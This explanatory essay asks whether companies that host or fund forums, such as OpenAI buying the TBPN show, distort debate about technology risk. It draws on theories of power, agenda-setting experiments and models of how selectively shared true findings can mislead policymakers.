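# Whether industry control of forums and agendas distorts public debate about technology risk

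## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, bought TBPN, a three-hour live talk show about technology and finance that airs every weekday. OpenAI placed the show in its strategy organisation and promised that the hosts would keep choosing their own guests (OpenAI, 2026).

Companies that make a risky technology often own, pay for or fill the places where people discuss its risks. Some political scientists argue that this can give the companies power that is easy to miss, because whoever decides what a debate is about can dominate it even when nobody visibly loses an argument. A forum here means any place where people discuss a risk before an audience that matters, such as a conference, summit, hearing, drafting group, news outlet or online feed. The convener calls the meeting and chooses its topics, guests and speakers. Agenda control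 is the power to decide which options or questions a group considers, and in what order.

The audience does not need to be large. Michigan Public (2026) reported that TBPN had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 on YouTube, but described its viewers as start-up founders, wealthy investors and executives. OpenAI is also not the only company to own such a forum. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) lists several others, including the financial technology company Plaid, which had bought This Week in Fintech a month earlier.

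### Three views of power

The argument about how to detect this kind of power grew out of studies of American towns. In the 1950s, sociologists tended to find that a small elite ran a city, while political scientists tended to find that power was spread among many groups. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, thought this pattern was too regular to be a coincidence and that each camp had chosen a method that predetermined its findings. The social theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974, sorted the positions into three views, each of which counts more things as power than the one before.

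Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, held the narrowest view of power. He held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and he looked for power in decisions. In 1958 he set out what would show that a ruling elite exists. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group, there must be a fair sample of important decisions on which its wishes conflicted with those of other groups, and it must have regularly got its way. Dahl then studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had initiated proposals that passed, who had vetoed proposals and whose proposals had failed. Different people won in different areas, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Applied to a conference, the method would mean counting who won the votes, and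 its great advantage is that two observers can check each other's count.

The problem is how decisions get onto the list. In 1960 another political scientist, E. E. Schattschneider, wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". He used the term "mobilisation of bias" to mean that the rules, habits and beliefs of any institution favour some issues and groups over others. Bachrach and Baratz drew on this idea to describe a second face of power, which people exercise when they maintain values and procedures that stop certain issues from reaching the public.

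Bachrach and Baratz take their best example from Dahl's own evidence. New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, which dealt with redevelopment, neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl took that as a sign that it had next to no power, but he had also noticed that the mayor was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that the record fits equally well with a commission so powerful that the mayor never brought it anything it would object to.

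A year later Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, gave this sort of outcome a name. A non-decision comes about when something keeps an issue from coming up, so that nobody makes an open choice. They took the case of school administrators in a small rural town who had real grievances. The administrators knew the town's values, knew that it settled all its business by unanimous vote, and knew that people from outside the professions held the leading posts. So they kept quiet, and nobody ever had to rule against them. (Critics objected that nobody can observe a non-event, though the grievance and the town's habits do leave traces.)

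On this second view, power is still at work only if somebody has a grievance. Where an observer finds no conflict, open or hidden, Bachrach and Baratz would presume that people really do agree. Lukes objected that people may have no complaint because schooling, the mass media or control of information has shaped what they notice and want. He considered preventing conflict in this way the most effective use of power. An audience that had only ever heard about a technology's risks from the companies selling it might never think to ask for a different discussion, and might sincerely report that it was satisfied with the one it got.

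This third view is the easiest to abuse. Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, complained that an analyst who may decide what people's "real" interests are can accuse anyone who disagrees of false consciousness. Lukes answers that people are the final judges of their own interests, provided they choose independently of the power in question, and that researchers can observe what people do when that power weakens. This is a fair answer, but researchers cannot always find such moments, and Lukes concedes that evidence from them will never be conclusive.

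In the 2005 second edition, Lukes describes power as a capacity that its holder may never use, and considers it a mistake that the original text defined power by its exercise. This correction matters for a case like TBPN. OpenAI can own a talk show and leave it alone. The hosts can also, like the mayor of New Haven, guess what would cause displeasure and not propose it, and the two situations may look the same from the outside.

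### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than agenda control, and people often make it loosely. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers. A bad law that no company influenced is therefore not capture, and neither is a rule that companies lobbied for but that serves the public. The harmful outcome can be too little regulation or too much. In the classic model, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms support strict rules because such rules keep out new competitors.

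Control of forums is one of several routes to influence. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms, of which the experts they interviewed most often mentioned steering policy conversations towards some problems and away from others. Other mechanisms work through intermediaries such as journalists, academics and standards bodies, and these count towards capture only if the intermediaries then influence policy.

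Some industry participation is, in their words, "both inevitable and desirable". Regulators need technical expertise and information about what happens inside companies, and AI companies have a great deal of both. A hearing about a particular system's failures would be worse without the people who built the system. So the presence of industry speakers, even many of them, cannot by itself be evidence of a problem.

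The definition is weak because it relies on the public interest, a term that Wei and colleagues admit is often ill-defined. They decline to say which AI policies would count as captured, because people disagree about the goals of AI regulation and some of those goals conflict. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, since companies make them too, at times when doing so seems to serve their own interests.

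### Distorted compared with what?

A similar difficulty arises before any policy is considered: choosing the standard for judging distortion, on which the whole subject depends. Distortion is a lasting gap, caused by control of a forum, between what people discuss or believe there and a stated standard. At least four standards are possible, and two people arguing about the same conference can easily have different ones in mind.

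One standard for judging distortion is the full body of evidence. A forum falls short of it when the audience hears only part of what researchers know and the missing part supports the opposite conclusion. This typically happens through selective sharing, which means passing on only the true findings that favour one side. The standard is hard to apply because somebody has to assemble all the evidence, and for a new product, the company that convened the meeting may hold much of it.

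The spread of expert opinion is easier to measure. If a survey finds that a third of specialists think a risk is serious, roughly a third of the speakers should think so too. But a panel could match the survey and still reflect industry influence, because company money may already have shifted opinion in the field. One mechanism Wei and colleagues list is academic capture, in which companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers.

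Bachrach and Baratz's work suggests a different standard, the concerns of the people the technology affects. In a later book, which Lukes summarises, they tell the observer to look for grievances, including those that have never gained public attention. This can identify topics missing from the debate that the evidence and the experts may also omit, since a topic nobody has studied may still matter to thousands of people. It does not show whether their worries are well founded. If Lukes is right about the third view, some of the people a technology harms will also have no worry to report.

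The last of the four standards, and the only one that bears directly on cause, is the debate that would have taken place under another convener. Lukes argues that every claim about power contains a comparison of this kind, stated or implied: without A, B would have thought or acted differently. Anyone who makes the claim must give a reason to believe this and explain how A made the difference.

This comparison can mislead, though. Lukes imagines two people who act on B at the same moment, either of whom could have changed B's course alone. Both have exercised power, yet removing either one would have made no difference. Similarly, if one AI company replaced another as host of a summit, the programme might come out much the same, but that would show only that the two companies like similar programmes. The imagined replacement must have different interests. Even then, the comparison shows how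 the two programmes differ but not which was better.

TBPN shows how hard it can be to use a show's earlier coverage as a baseline. At the time of the sale, Michigan Public described the show as a mix of friendly interviews with "tech titans", industry gossip and celebrations of funding rounds. Its hosts came from start-ups, not journalism, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in the first company of one of them, John Coogan. If the show is gentle with OpenAI now that OpenAI owns it, the purchase may not be the reason.

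To see how the standards conflict, suppose that a company selling software for screening job applicants hosts a public discussion of the software's risks. Twenty studies have compared such software with human recruiters. Fourteen found the software more accurate, and six found it less accurate. The speakers cite ten of the studies, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and describe them fairly. The panel passes when measured against the evidence, because 70% of the studies cited are favourable, the same share as in the literature.

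Now suppose that most rejected applicants would complain, if asked, that they cannot appeal to a human being, but no study has looked at appeals, so no speaker mentions them. The panel then fails when judged against the concerns of the people affected. Comparing it with what another convener would have arranged gives a result that depends on the convener. A trade union might have given appeals half the time, but a rival software firm would probably have booked much the same speakers. The host may have done nothing underhand and just invited people who publish on the subject, all of whom work on accuracy. A finding of distortion therefore means little unless its author states which standard the forum failed.

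### The links in a full proof

A panel could fail all four standards and still change nothing outside the room. Anyone who wants to show that control of forums has bent public debate, and policy along with it, has to establish four things:

1. A company, or someone acting for it, controls a forum's topics, guests or order of business.
2. Because of that control, what people discuss in the forum departs from a stated standard.
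3. The audience ends up with beliefs about the risk, or about which risks matter, that it would not otherwise have held.
4. Those beliefs lead to a policy, or to the lack of one, that would not otherwise have come about.

Control is usually the easiest part to document, because contracts, sponsor lists and guest lists exist. TBPN's control is fairly well documented, but the evidence is mixed. Axios reported that the show would answer to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and, citing the Wall Street Journal, that its advertising business would wind down. TBPN had been profitable and had expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, so the change removes a source of income that did not depend on its owner. The promise about guests and editorial decisions is evidence of independence. Comparing episodes from before and after the sale could separately test whether the forum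 has become skewed. Axios thought it unclear whether the show could still get interviews with OpenAI's competitors. If they stayed away, the range of guests would narrow even if no one at OpenAI interfered.

Someone who thinks each of the four links has a 70% chance of being true, if the earlier ones are, should also give the whole chain only about a 24% chance.

A forum can change policy without changing what the general public believes if it is a drafting group or if officials make up most of its audience. Perhaps only a few dozen people then have to change their minds, which makes the effect easier to bring about and harder to detect in an opinion poll. A policy changed in this way is captured only if it also goes against the public interest, which evidence about guest lists cannot establish.

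## How the choice and order of options decides a group's verdict

A chair can change a committee's decision without changing any member's opinion. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, explains how this can happen with as few as three voters.

Suppose a committee must choose one policy for a risky technology: a voluntary code (V), a licensing scheme (L) or a law that makes companies liable for harm (D). The first voter ranks them V, D, L, from best to worst. The second ranks them L, V, D, and the third D, L, V.

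If the committee compares the options two at a time, V beats D by two votes to one, since only the third voter prefers D. D beats L, since only the second voter prefers L. But L beats V, since only the first voter prefers V. Each voter's ranking is consistent, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the committee picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

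A chair who wants the voluntary code can therefore put D against L first, then the winner against V. D wins the first vote and V wins the second. The chair has not cast a vote, broken a rule or misled anyone. A researcher using Dahl's method, which judges power by who wins decisions, would find two honest majority votes and no sign of a powerful chair. But with the same three voters, whichever option the chair saved for the last vote would have won.

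### Voters who look ahead

This agenda fails if the voters know one another's rankings and think one step ahead. They can see that D would lose to V in the second vote and that L would beat V. So the first vote, between D and L, in effect decides whether V or L wins. The first voter wants V, so votes for D. The second wants L and votes for L. The third likes D best but can't get it, and votes for L because it is better than V. L wins by two votes to one and then beats V by the same margin.

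The chair can think ahead too, though. The winner under each order depends on which kind of voter the chair faces:

| First vote | Option saved for last | Winner if voters take each vote at face value | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| D against L | V | V | L |
| V against D | L | L | D |
| L against V | D | D | V |

A chair who wants V and expects the voters to look ahead should save D for the last vote. The second voter then chooses V over L in the first vote, because L would lose to D in the second, and V wins both votes. Looking ahead therefore helps voters prevent V from winning only if the chair has misjudged them.

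Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, drew a similar conclusion about laboratory committees that took a fixed series of two-way votes. At first, their subjects voted for whichever of the two options they preferred, but more of them voted strategically as they gained experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences increased strategic voting more than announcing how many voters held each ranking. A standing committee is therefore probably harder to manipulate through the agenda than a group of strangers who meet once.

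The problem gets worse when there are more options. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies differ in several respects, majority circles can be so extensive that a chair can lead voters who don't look ahead to any result. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found in 1984 that the chair can achieve less when voters do look ahead. But they assumed that the chair fixes the whole sequence of proposals in advance, and real chairs can often see how one vote goes before choosing the next proposal.

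*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the chair can wait through several rounds of voting. In one example with four policies, the chair prefers w to x, x to y and y to z, and policy z is in force. Three voters rank the policies, from best to worst, z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x, so all three prefer z to w. The chair still gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w.

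The voters foresee this and still approve each step. In the first round, they can work out that accepting y eventually leads to w and refusing it eventually leads to x, and two of the three prefer w to x. All three would rather stay at z. But if z survived to the last round, the chair would propose y and two of them would vote for it, so no voter can rely on the others to keep refusing.

This works only if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that in the standard model of policy choice this is almost always true when policies vary along three or more dimensions. A chair whose question has fewer dimensions can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues, even settled ones. The chair also needs a deadline. Earlier researchers found that the chair loses most of this power when the group can keep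 reopening the matter indefinitely, so a chair has good reason to invent a deadline where none exists.

### Take it or leave it

Often one option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. If that option is on the list, it wins regardless of the order in which the head-to-head votes are held. Leaving it off the list is a form of the second face of power described by Bachrach and Baratz, in which some issues never come up for decision.

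*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the best-known model of a chair who controls the list of options. Only one body, such as a school board, can make a proposal. Voters can accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback already fixed by law takes effect.

Suppose rules for a technology range in strictness from 0 (no rule) to 100, and each voter prefers whichever available rule is closest to their own ideal. The median voter, with equal numbers of voters on the stricter and laxer sides, wants 50. If anyone could make proposals, 50 would win, because a majority prefers it to any other number. But suppose there is no rule now and only an industry body may propose one. It would like a light rule of 10, perhaps to reassure customers. The median voter accepts this offer because 10 is 40 points from their ideal, while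 no rule is 50 points away. Everyone who wants a stricter rule than the median voter does also accepts.

The same electorate would also have accepted a proposal of 99 from a campaigner for strict rules, since 99 is 49 points from the median voter's ideal. When only one proposal is allowed, the result depends heavily on who makes it.

The result also depends on the fallback. If a rule of 30 were already in force, voters would reject an offer of 10, and the industry body could do no better than keep the 30. If the fallback were 90, which the median voter would find much too strict, the industry body could get 11. The more the median voter dislikes the fallback, whichever side of 50 it is on, the more power the industry body has.

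Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials who want the largest possible budget. A highway department can get more money for a new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, although a cost-benefit analysis would not normally justify a bigger bridge for that reason. For the same reason, they doubted the American proposals of the time to make agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years, because the threat of a zero budget would help an agency whose programme a majority could not bear to lose.

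Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test. School districts in Oregon needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which the state calculated from what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. This limit was the fallback if voters refused, and in many districts it was zero. If school boards had the power described in the model, districts with a low 1916 figure should have spent more in the 1970s than otherwise similar districts with a high one. If proposals competed, the 1916 figure should make no difference. This is a good test because it is hard to see why else low spending in 1916 would lead to high spending sixty years later. They were still developing the statistical work when they published.

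The model is a simplification in which the proposer knows what every voter wants, everyone votes, and there is only one vote, so nobody can reject a bad offer in the hope of a better one next year. Romer and Rosenthal trace the proposer's power to the lack of rival proposals. In the example above, anyone who could propose a rule of 40 would defeat the rule of 10. They leave open whether competition for the right to propose would bring the result all the way back to the median voter's ideal. They also credit agenda control with always producing a decision, which open majority voting may not do.

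### The flying club

In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott, both at the California Institute of Technology, belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of which types. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) recounts that earlier meetings had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club was to decide by majority vote at one more meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed one to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

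An agenda like theirs divides the options into groups, and members vote between the groups, for instance by settling the size of the fleet before the types of aircraft. To predict the result, Levine and Plott had to assume how people choose between groups. They used three rules. A member might vote for the group that contains their favourite option, against the group that contains their least favourite, or for the group whose options they like better on average.

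The choice of rule can change the outcome. If the committee deciding on V, L and D first votes on whether to have any binding law, it is choosing between V and the pair L and D. The first voter will choose V and the third will choose the pair. The second voter ranks the options L, V, D, so the pair contains both this voter's favourite and least favourite. If this voter chooses the pair in the hope of getting L, the committee ends up with a binding law. If the voter chooses V to avoid D, the committee ends up with the voluntary code.

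Levine and Plott thought that an agenda influences a group in two ways. It limits what members learn about each other's preferences, because each vote reveals only their answers to the question asked. It also limits their strategies, because they can vote only on the groupings of options in front of them and may have no way to support a compromise that cuts across those groupings.

The flying club is weak evidence because nobody can rerun the meeting with a different agenda, so Levine and Plott (1975) also reported several series of laboratory committ experiments in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*. They concluded that the agenda is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that its effect is systematic enough to model mathematically. In their 1978 article, they limited this claim to "a range of circumstances" and said that nobody yet knew the boundaries of that range.

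### Steering a group through its subcommittees

Four decades later, Plott returned to the problem with an experiment that better shows how large the effect can be. Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, had groups of ten Caltech students choose one of fifteen options. Each student's pay depended on the group's choice, and different students earned the most from different options. Students earned an average of $51 per session, or about $1.70 per decision. One option would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote, so ordinary majority voting should have led the group to it.

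The experimenters chose five targets and tried to steer each of two groups to each target three times, without changing anyone's preferences or votes. They split each group of ten into two subcommittees of five, gave each subcommittee seven options, and let it send one to a final vote of all ten members. For one target, B, they sent the natural winner, A, to a subcommittee in which most members preferred G. G then went forward, and the full group chose B over G. A majority of the ten preferred A to B, but the group never voted between them.

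This method produced the target result in 27 of 30 decisions, whereas picking at random would have produced it in about two. Afterwards, 80% of the students thought the results accurately reflected people's preferences, and 55% thought the process was fair.

In other sessions, only the chair of each subcommittee could second a motion. This gave the chair an obvious veto but left the designers with less precise control, and the group chose the target in 10 of 30 decisions. Only 25% of students thought those results reflected preferences, and 15% thought the process was fair. The students objected to this visible form of power even though it was less effective than the other method.

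I would not read 27 out of 30 as an estimate of what happens in real organisations.

All 30 came from two groups of ten, the designers knew every member's full ranking, and the students could not talk to each other. About 94% of votes went to the option the voter preferred, so hardly anyone was voting strategically to counter the agenda.

### Talk, trust and resentment

Free discussion lets members find out what the others want and agree on a joint plan, but it is a less reliable safeguard against the agenda's influence than one might expect. Levine and Plott's early committees had allowed very little discussion. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed a new experiment to make discussion easy, and the agenda was still the predominant influence on the outcome.

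Members might also punish a chair who abuses the position. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) tested this with committees of three that voted on three proposals, any number of which could pass. Each proposal gave one member six points and took two points from each of the others. Purely selfish members would vote down everything, but if all three proposals passed, everyone would gain two points. Members therefore had a reason to support someone else's proposal in the hope of a favour in return. A proposal does best near the start, while its beneficiary can still repay the favour.

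The experiment had 225 participants, and the order was set at random by a computer in some sessions and by a chair in others. Most chairs chose an order that suited themselves, and members whom that order disadvantaged voted less often for the chair's proposal. But members who benefited from the order supported the chair more often, and the punishment was too weak to stop chairs from gaining by manipulation. Members also punished chairs mostly when ballots were secret. When votes were public, the chair could see who had refused support and refuse them in turn. Chairs softened the effect of their manipulation by returning support more often than other members did.

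Control of the order can also give no advantage. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, gave each committee member one bonus vote to use on any proposal, and found that it made no difference whether a chair set the order. Fischbacher and Schudy point out that members in Casella's design did not know one another's preferences and voted in secret, so they had little opportunity to trade favours.

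### From committees to conferences

Conferences seldom vote, so the results about majority circles rarely apply to them directly. The take-it-or-leave-it model applies more easily. Many official meetings end with a joint statement, and if the host drafts it and circulates it on the last afternoon, each delegation has to choose between that text and no statement at all. A delegation may well sign a text far from the one it wanted if it prefers that text to no statement. The host's advantage should shrink if delegates can propose a rival text or expect to meet again soon.

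Parallel sessions can work much like Plott and Merlob's subcommittees when each session reports one recommendation to the full meeting. A proposal that most participants would support may never reach the full meeting because the organisers assigned it to a session where most people preferred something else. Levine and Plott's point about information applies even when nobody votes. If the organisers ask participants only which form of licensing they favour, nobody learns how many would have preferred liability.

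Other parts of the theory do not transfer to conferences. All of these models assume that people's preferences stay fixed, and the laboratory experimenters paid people to have particular preferences. A conference is largely an attempt to change what people believe, and no theorem about the order of votes predicts how far it will succeed. The cleverest agendas also depend on knowing how each participant ranks the options, and the organiser of a 500-person meeting rarely knows this. Participants who dislike the conclusions can usually ignore them, publish a dissent or hold another meeting, whereas a flying club has to use the fleet it votes for. To use this research against a convener, a critic would therefore first need to identify where the meeting decided something, such as in a communiqué, a shortlist or a set of recommendations, and then who else could have proposed an alternative.

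## How a selection of true findings can mislead

Whoever controls a forum can also change what its audience believes without making a false statement. In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American cigarette companies had just created, sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The committee used it to promote research that suited the industry and question research that did not. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

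It is hard to know how much difference such efforts made. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money, so regulation might have been slow anyway. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) therefore built a computer model in which they could remove the propaganda and see what changed.

### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

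In the model, everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. A new treatment, B, works slightly more often, but at the start the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist begins with a random credence in B, which is the probability they assign to B being better. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 test B, while the others use A and produce no new evidence about B. The scientists then update their credences using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

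Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, with credences below 0.5, and hear directly from some or all of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policymakers only those that favour A. This is pure selective sharing, because the propagandist doesn't fake results, pay anyone or speak to the scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues looked at the runs in which the scientists correctly became almost certain that B was better, which were at least 90% of the total. The policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist, but under many settings, adding one made the policymakers almost certain that B was worse.

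### Ten true reports

Suppose B works 55% of the time, the only other possibility anyone considers is 45%, and each study consists of ten trials. The odds on B are the probability that it is better divided by the probability that it is worse. A study with k successes multiplies those odds by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(2k − 10)

Six successes multiply the odds by about 1.49, five leave them unchanged and four multiply them by about 0.67. Because each study has only ten trials, about 26% of honest studies have four successes or fewer and so wrongly favour A, and another 23% have exactly five and favour neither treatment.

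A policymaker might start with a credence of 0.25, or odds of one to three. One report of four successes lowers it to about 0.18, and ten such reports lower it to about 0.006. The scientists would have to run about 38 studies to produce ten that favour A. Seeing all 38, with typical results, would have raised the policymaker's credence above 0.99.

All ten reports are accurate, and the policymaker's arithmetic is correct, but the policymaker wrongly treats the reports as a fair sample of the research.

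### What makes the trick stronger or weaker

A policymaker who also hears from scientists directly receives evidence on both sides. The table shows what share of the scientists a policymaker would need to hear from for the opposing evidence to cancel out on average. Weatherall and colleagues usually let a policymaker count a study twice if both its author and the propagandist report it, reasoning that repetition adds to the impact of evidence. The last column shows the share needed if the policymaker counts each study only once.

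| How often B works | Trials per study | Studies favouring A | Share of scientists to follow, counting repeats | Share to follow, ignoring repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 41% | Even all of them are too few | 59% |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 79% | 44% |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The propagandist does best when the treatments differ only slightly and the studies are small, because chance then produces more misleading results to pass on. Weatherall and colleagues note that medicine often fits this description, since human bodies vary so much. In their simulations, policymakers did better when two scientists ran 50 trials each than when ten scientists ran ten each, although both groups ran 100 trials in total.

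Having more scientists in a field does not necessarily help policymakers, because the extra scientists mostly give the propagandist more findings to choose from. A policymaker who has time to follow ten scientists, and who counts repeated findings more than once, is just above the 79% threshold in a field of twelve (83%) and far below it in a field of twenty (50%).

A long dispute can make things worse too. When the propagandist is winning, each new round of studies takes policymakers further from the truth, so they are better off if the scientists agree quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had earlier shown that scientists who share results with only a few colleagues are often more likely to reach the truth, because one run of bad luck does not mislead them all at once, but that they also take longer to agree. Limited sharing may therefore be better for the scientists but worse for the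 public.

### Running studies and hiding some of them

In a variant called biased production, the propagandist runs studies of B, using the same methods as everyone else, and publishes only those that favour A. The propagandist benefits from a bigger budget, and also from splitting it among many small studies. With enough money to test 1,000 patients, a propagandist who ran one large study would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting a result that favoured A. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, which the propagandist could publish while leaving out every success.

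When a propagandist can use only its own studies, extra scientists help policymakers, because the propagandist cannot use their results. Weatherall and colleagues think that selectively sharing other people's work is often the better strategy for a company, particularly when the field is large and the question is hard. Running studies costs money and may produce results the company doesn't want, and readers may dismiss the studies when they learn who paid. Sharing other people's work is cheap and harder to detect.

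The simulations show that these tactics could have worked in the tobacco case even on policymakers who reason well from what they are given, which makes the historians' account more plausible. They do not prove that any of this happened, and the model has no realistic numbers from which to estimate how large the effect was in the 1950s.

### A journalist who gives both sides equal space

Someone with no stake in the answer can have the same effect, though a weaker one. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial topics, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its preferred science on air.

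Weatherall and colleagues modelled the practice by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source of information. In each round the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats that side's result from the previous round.

The policymakers still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring B tended to be slightly stronger, but often much more slowly. With ten-trial studies and a success rate of 55%, a balanced pair provides only about a quarter as much evidence for B as two studies picked at random. If twenty scientists are testing B, a policymaker whose confidence in B starts at 0.25 would need about 54 rounds of balanced pairs to reach 0.99. Random pairs would take about 14 rounds, and seeing every result would take two. In the settings that Weatherall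 and colleagues tried, balance never made policymakers' beliefs more accurate than the other two policies did.

This argument against balancing evidence applies to factual questions with one right answer, but not to debates about who should bear a risk, where people can agree on the facts and still want different things.

### Funding the right methods

A company can also influence which findings exist without asking any researcher to change their mind. It can fund researchers whose methods already tend to give favorable results, as Holman and Bruner (2017) describe in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

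Their main example is a class of heart drugs. Irregular heartbeats come before most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that such drugs could threaten patients' survival, and the Harvard group judged them by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by whether they made irregular heartbeats less common, which takes days or weeks to establish rather than years. The drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle.

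The companies also organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate these drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths from heart disease was "unreasonably expensive", and another argued that researchers should not use Lown's system for grading patients' risk. Morganroth explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers who disagreed were in the audience, but none of them gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked.

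Suppressing irregular heartbeats gradually became the usual test of the drugs, even among researchers without industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a randomised trial that counted deaths showed that the drugs greatly increased the number of deaths. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

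Morganroth had held the same views before working with the companies, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his mind. But the case cannot show how much the money mattered, because a test that takes weeks might have become popular without it. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a group of twenty researchers choosing between no treatment, which succeeded 50% of the time, and a drug that succeeded 45% of the time. The researchers used different methods, some of which made the drug look better than it was.

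Each researcher ran between 50 and 100 trials per round. Occasionally one left, and a newcomer copied the method of someone already there, most often someone who ran many trials. The company paid for extra trials by anyone whose method overstated the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. As a result, the funded researchers had more data to share with colleagues, and more newcomers copied their methods.

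The more the company spent, the less likely the group was to settle on no treatment, even though funding never directly changed any researcher's beliefs or choice of experiment. If everyone used the same method, the money made no difference, because the company had no differences in method to select from. Even without a company, differences in method did some harm, since the group sometimes settled on a misleading method by chance.

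Money from an independent public funder made the group less accurate when the funder supported the most productive researchers and counted industry-funded trials towards their productivity, because the researchers the company favoured then qualified for public money as well. The group became considerably more accurate if the funder ignored those trials when assessing productivity.

The simulated researchers never examine one another's methods, so the model probably exaggerates how long such a bias can last. Real cardiologists eventually ran a trial that counted deaths, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead it.

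Industrial selection can also work through the choice of topic. Weatherall and colleagues note that the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper's work on asbestos and lung cancer. Hueper's research was sound and its conclusion was true, but it was useful to the industry because it drew attention to a cause of lung cancer other than smoking. A company can make both methods more effective by first increasing the supply of convenient findings and then sharing them selectively.

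### Listeners who expect a selection

The policymakers in these models are surprisingly trusting. Even if B worked only 45% of the time, only half of honest ten-trial studies would favour A, so ten in a row favouring A would happen about once in a thousand tries. A policymaker who received ten such reports from the same source ought to wonder whether it had withheld others.

How much this helps depends on what the listener knows. Suppose the policymaker with a credence of 0.25 receives ten reports and knows that the propagandist passes on every study that favours A. If the policymaker also knows that scientists have run 38 studies, the other 28 must not have favoured A, and the credence rises above 0.99. If the policymaker knows that there were only 20 studies, it stays at about 0.25. A trusting policymaker with the same ten reports would have ended up at 0.006.

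In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that listeners of this kind can force a speaker to reveal everything. Suppose sellers have products ranging in quality from 1 to 10 and can prove their quality at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better gains by speaking up. The remaining silent sellers range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 speak up too. This "unravelling" continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to speak, and buyers can safely treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

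The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information. If a company may never have tested its product for some danger, its silence about that danger is less revealing. The seller must also be able to prove the whole truth, and buyers must draw the inference.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory tests in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to become more sceptical about anything left out, but the receivers did not.

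Unravelling has a further problem when there is more evidence than anyone has time to present. A panel with one hour cannot go through 200 studies, so the convener has an innocent explanation for leaving out almost any of them. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this situation with 414 students. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, saw some lettered balls drawn from it and could show a receiver at most one of them, or at most three in other sessions. The letter most suggestive of a red urn was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. Senders earned more when receivers believed more strongly that the urn was red, and receivers earned more for accurate guesses.

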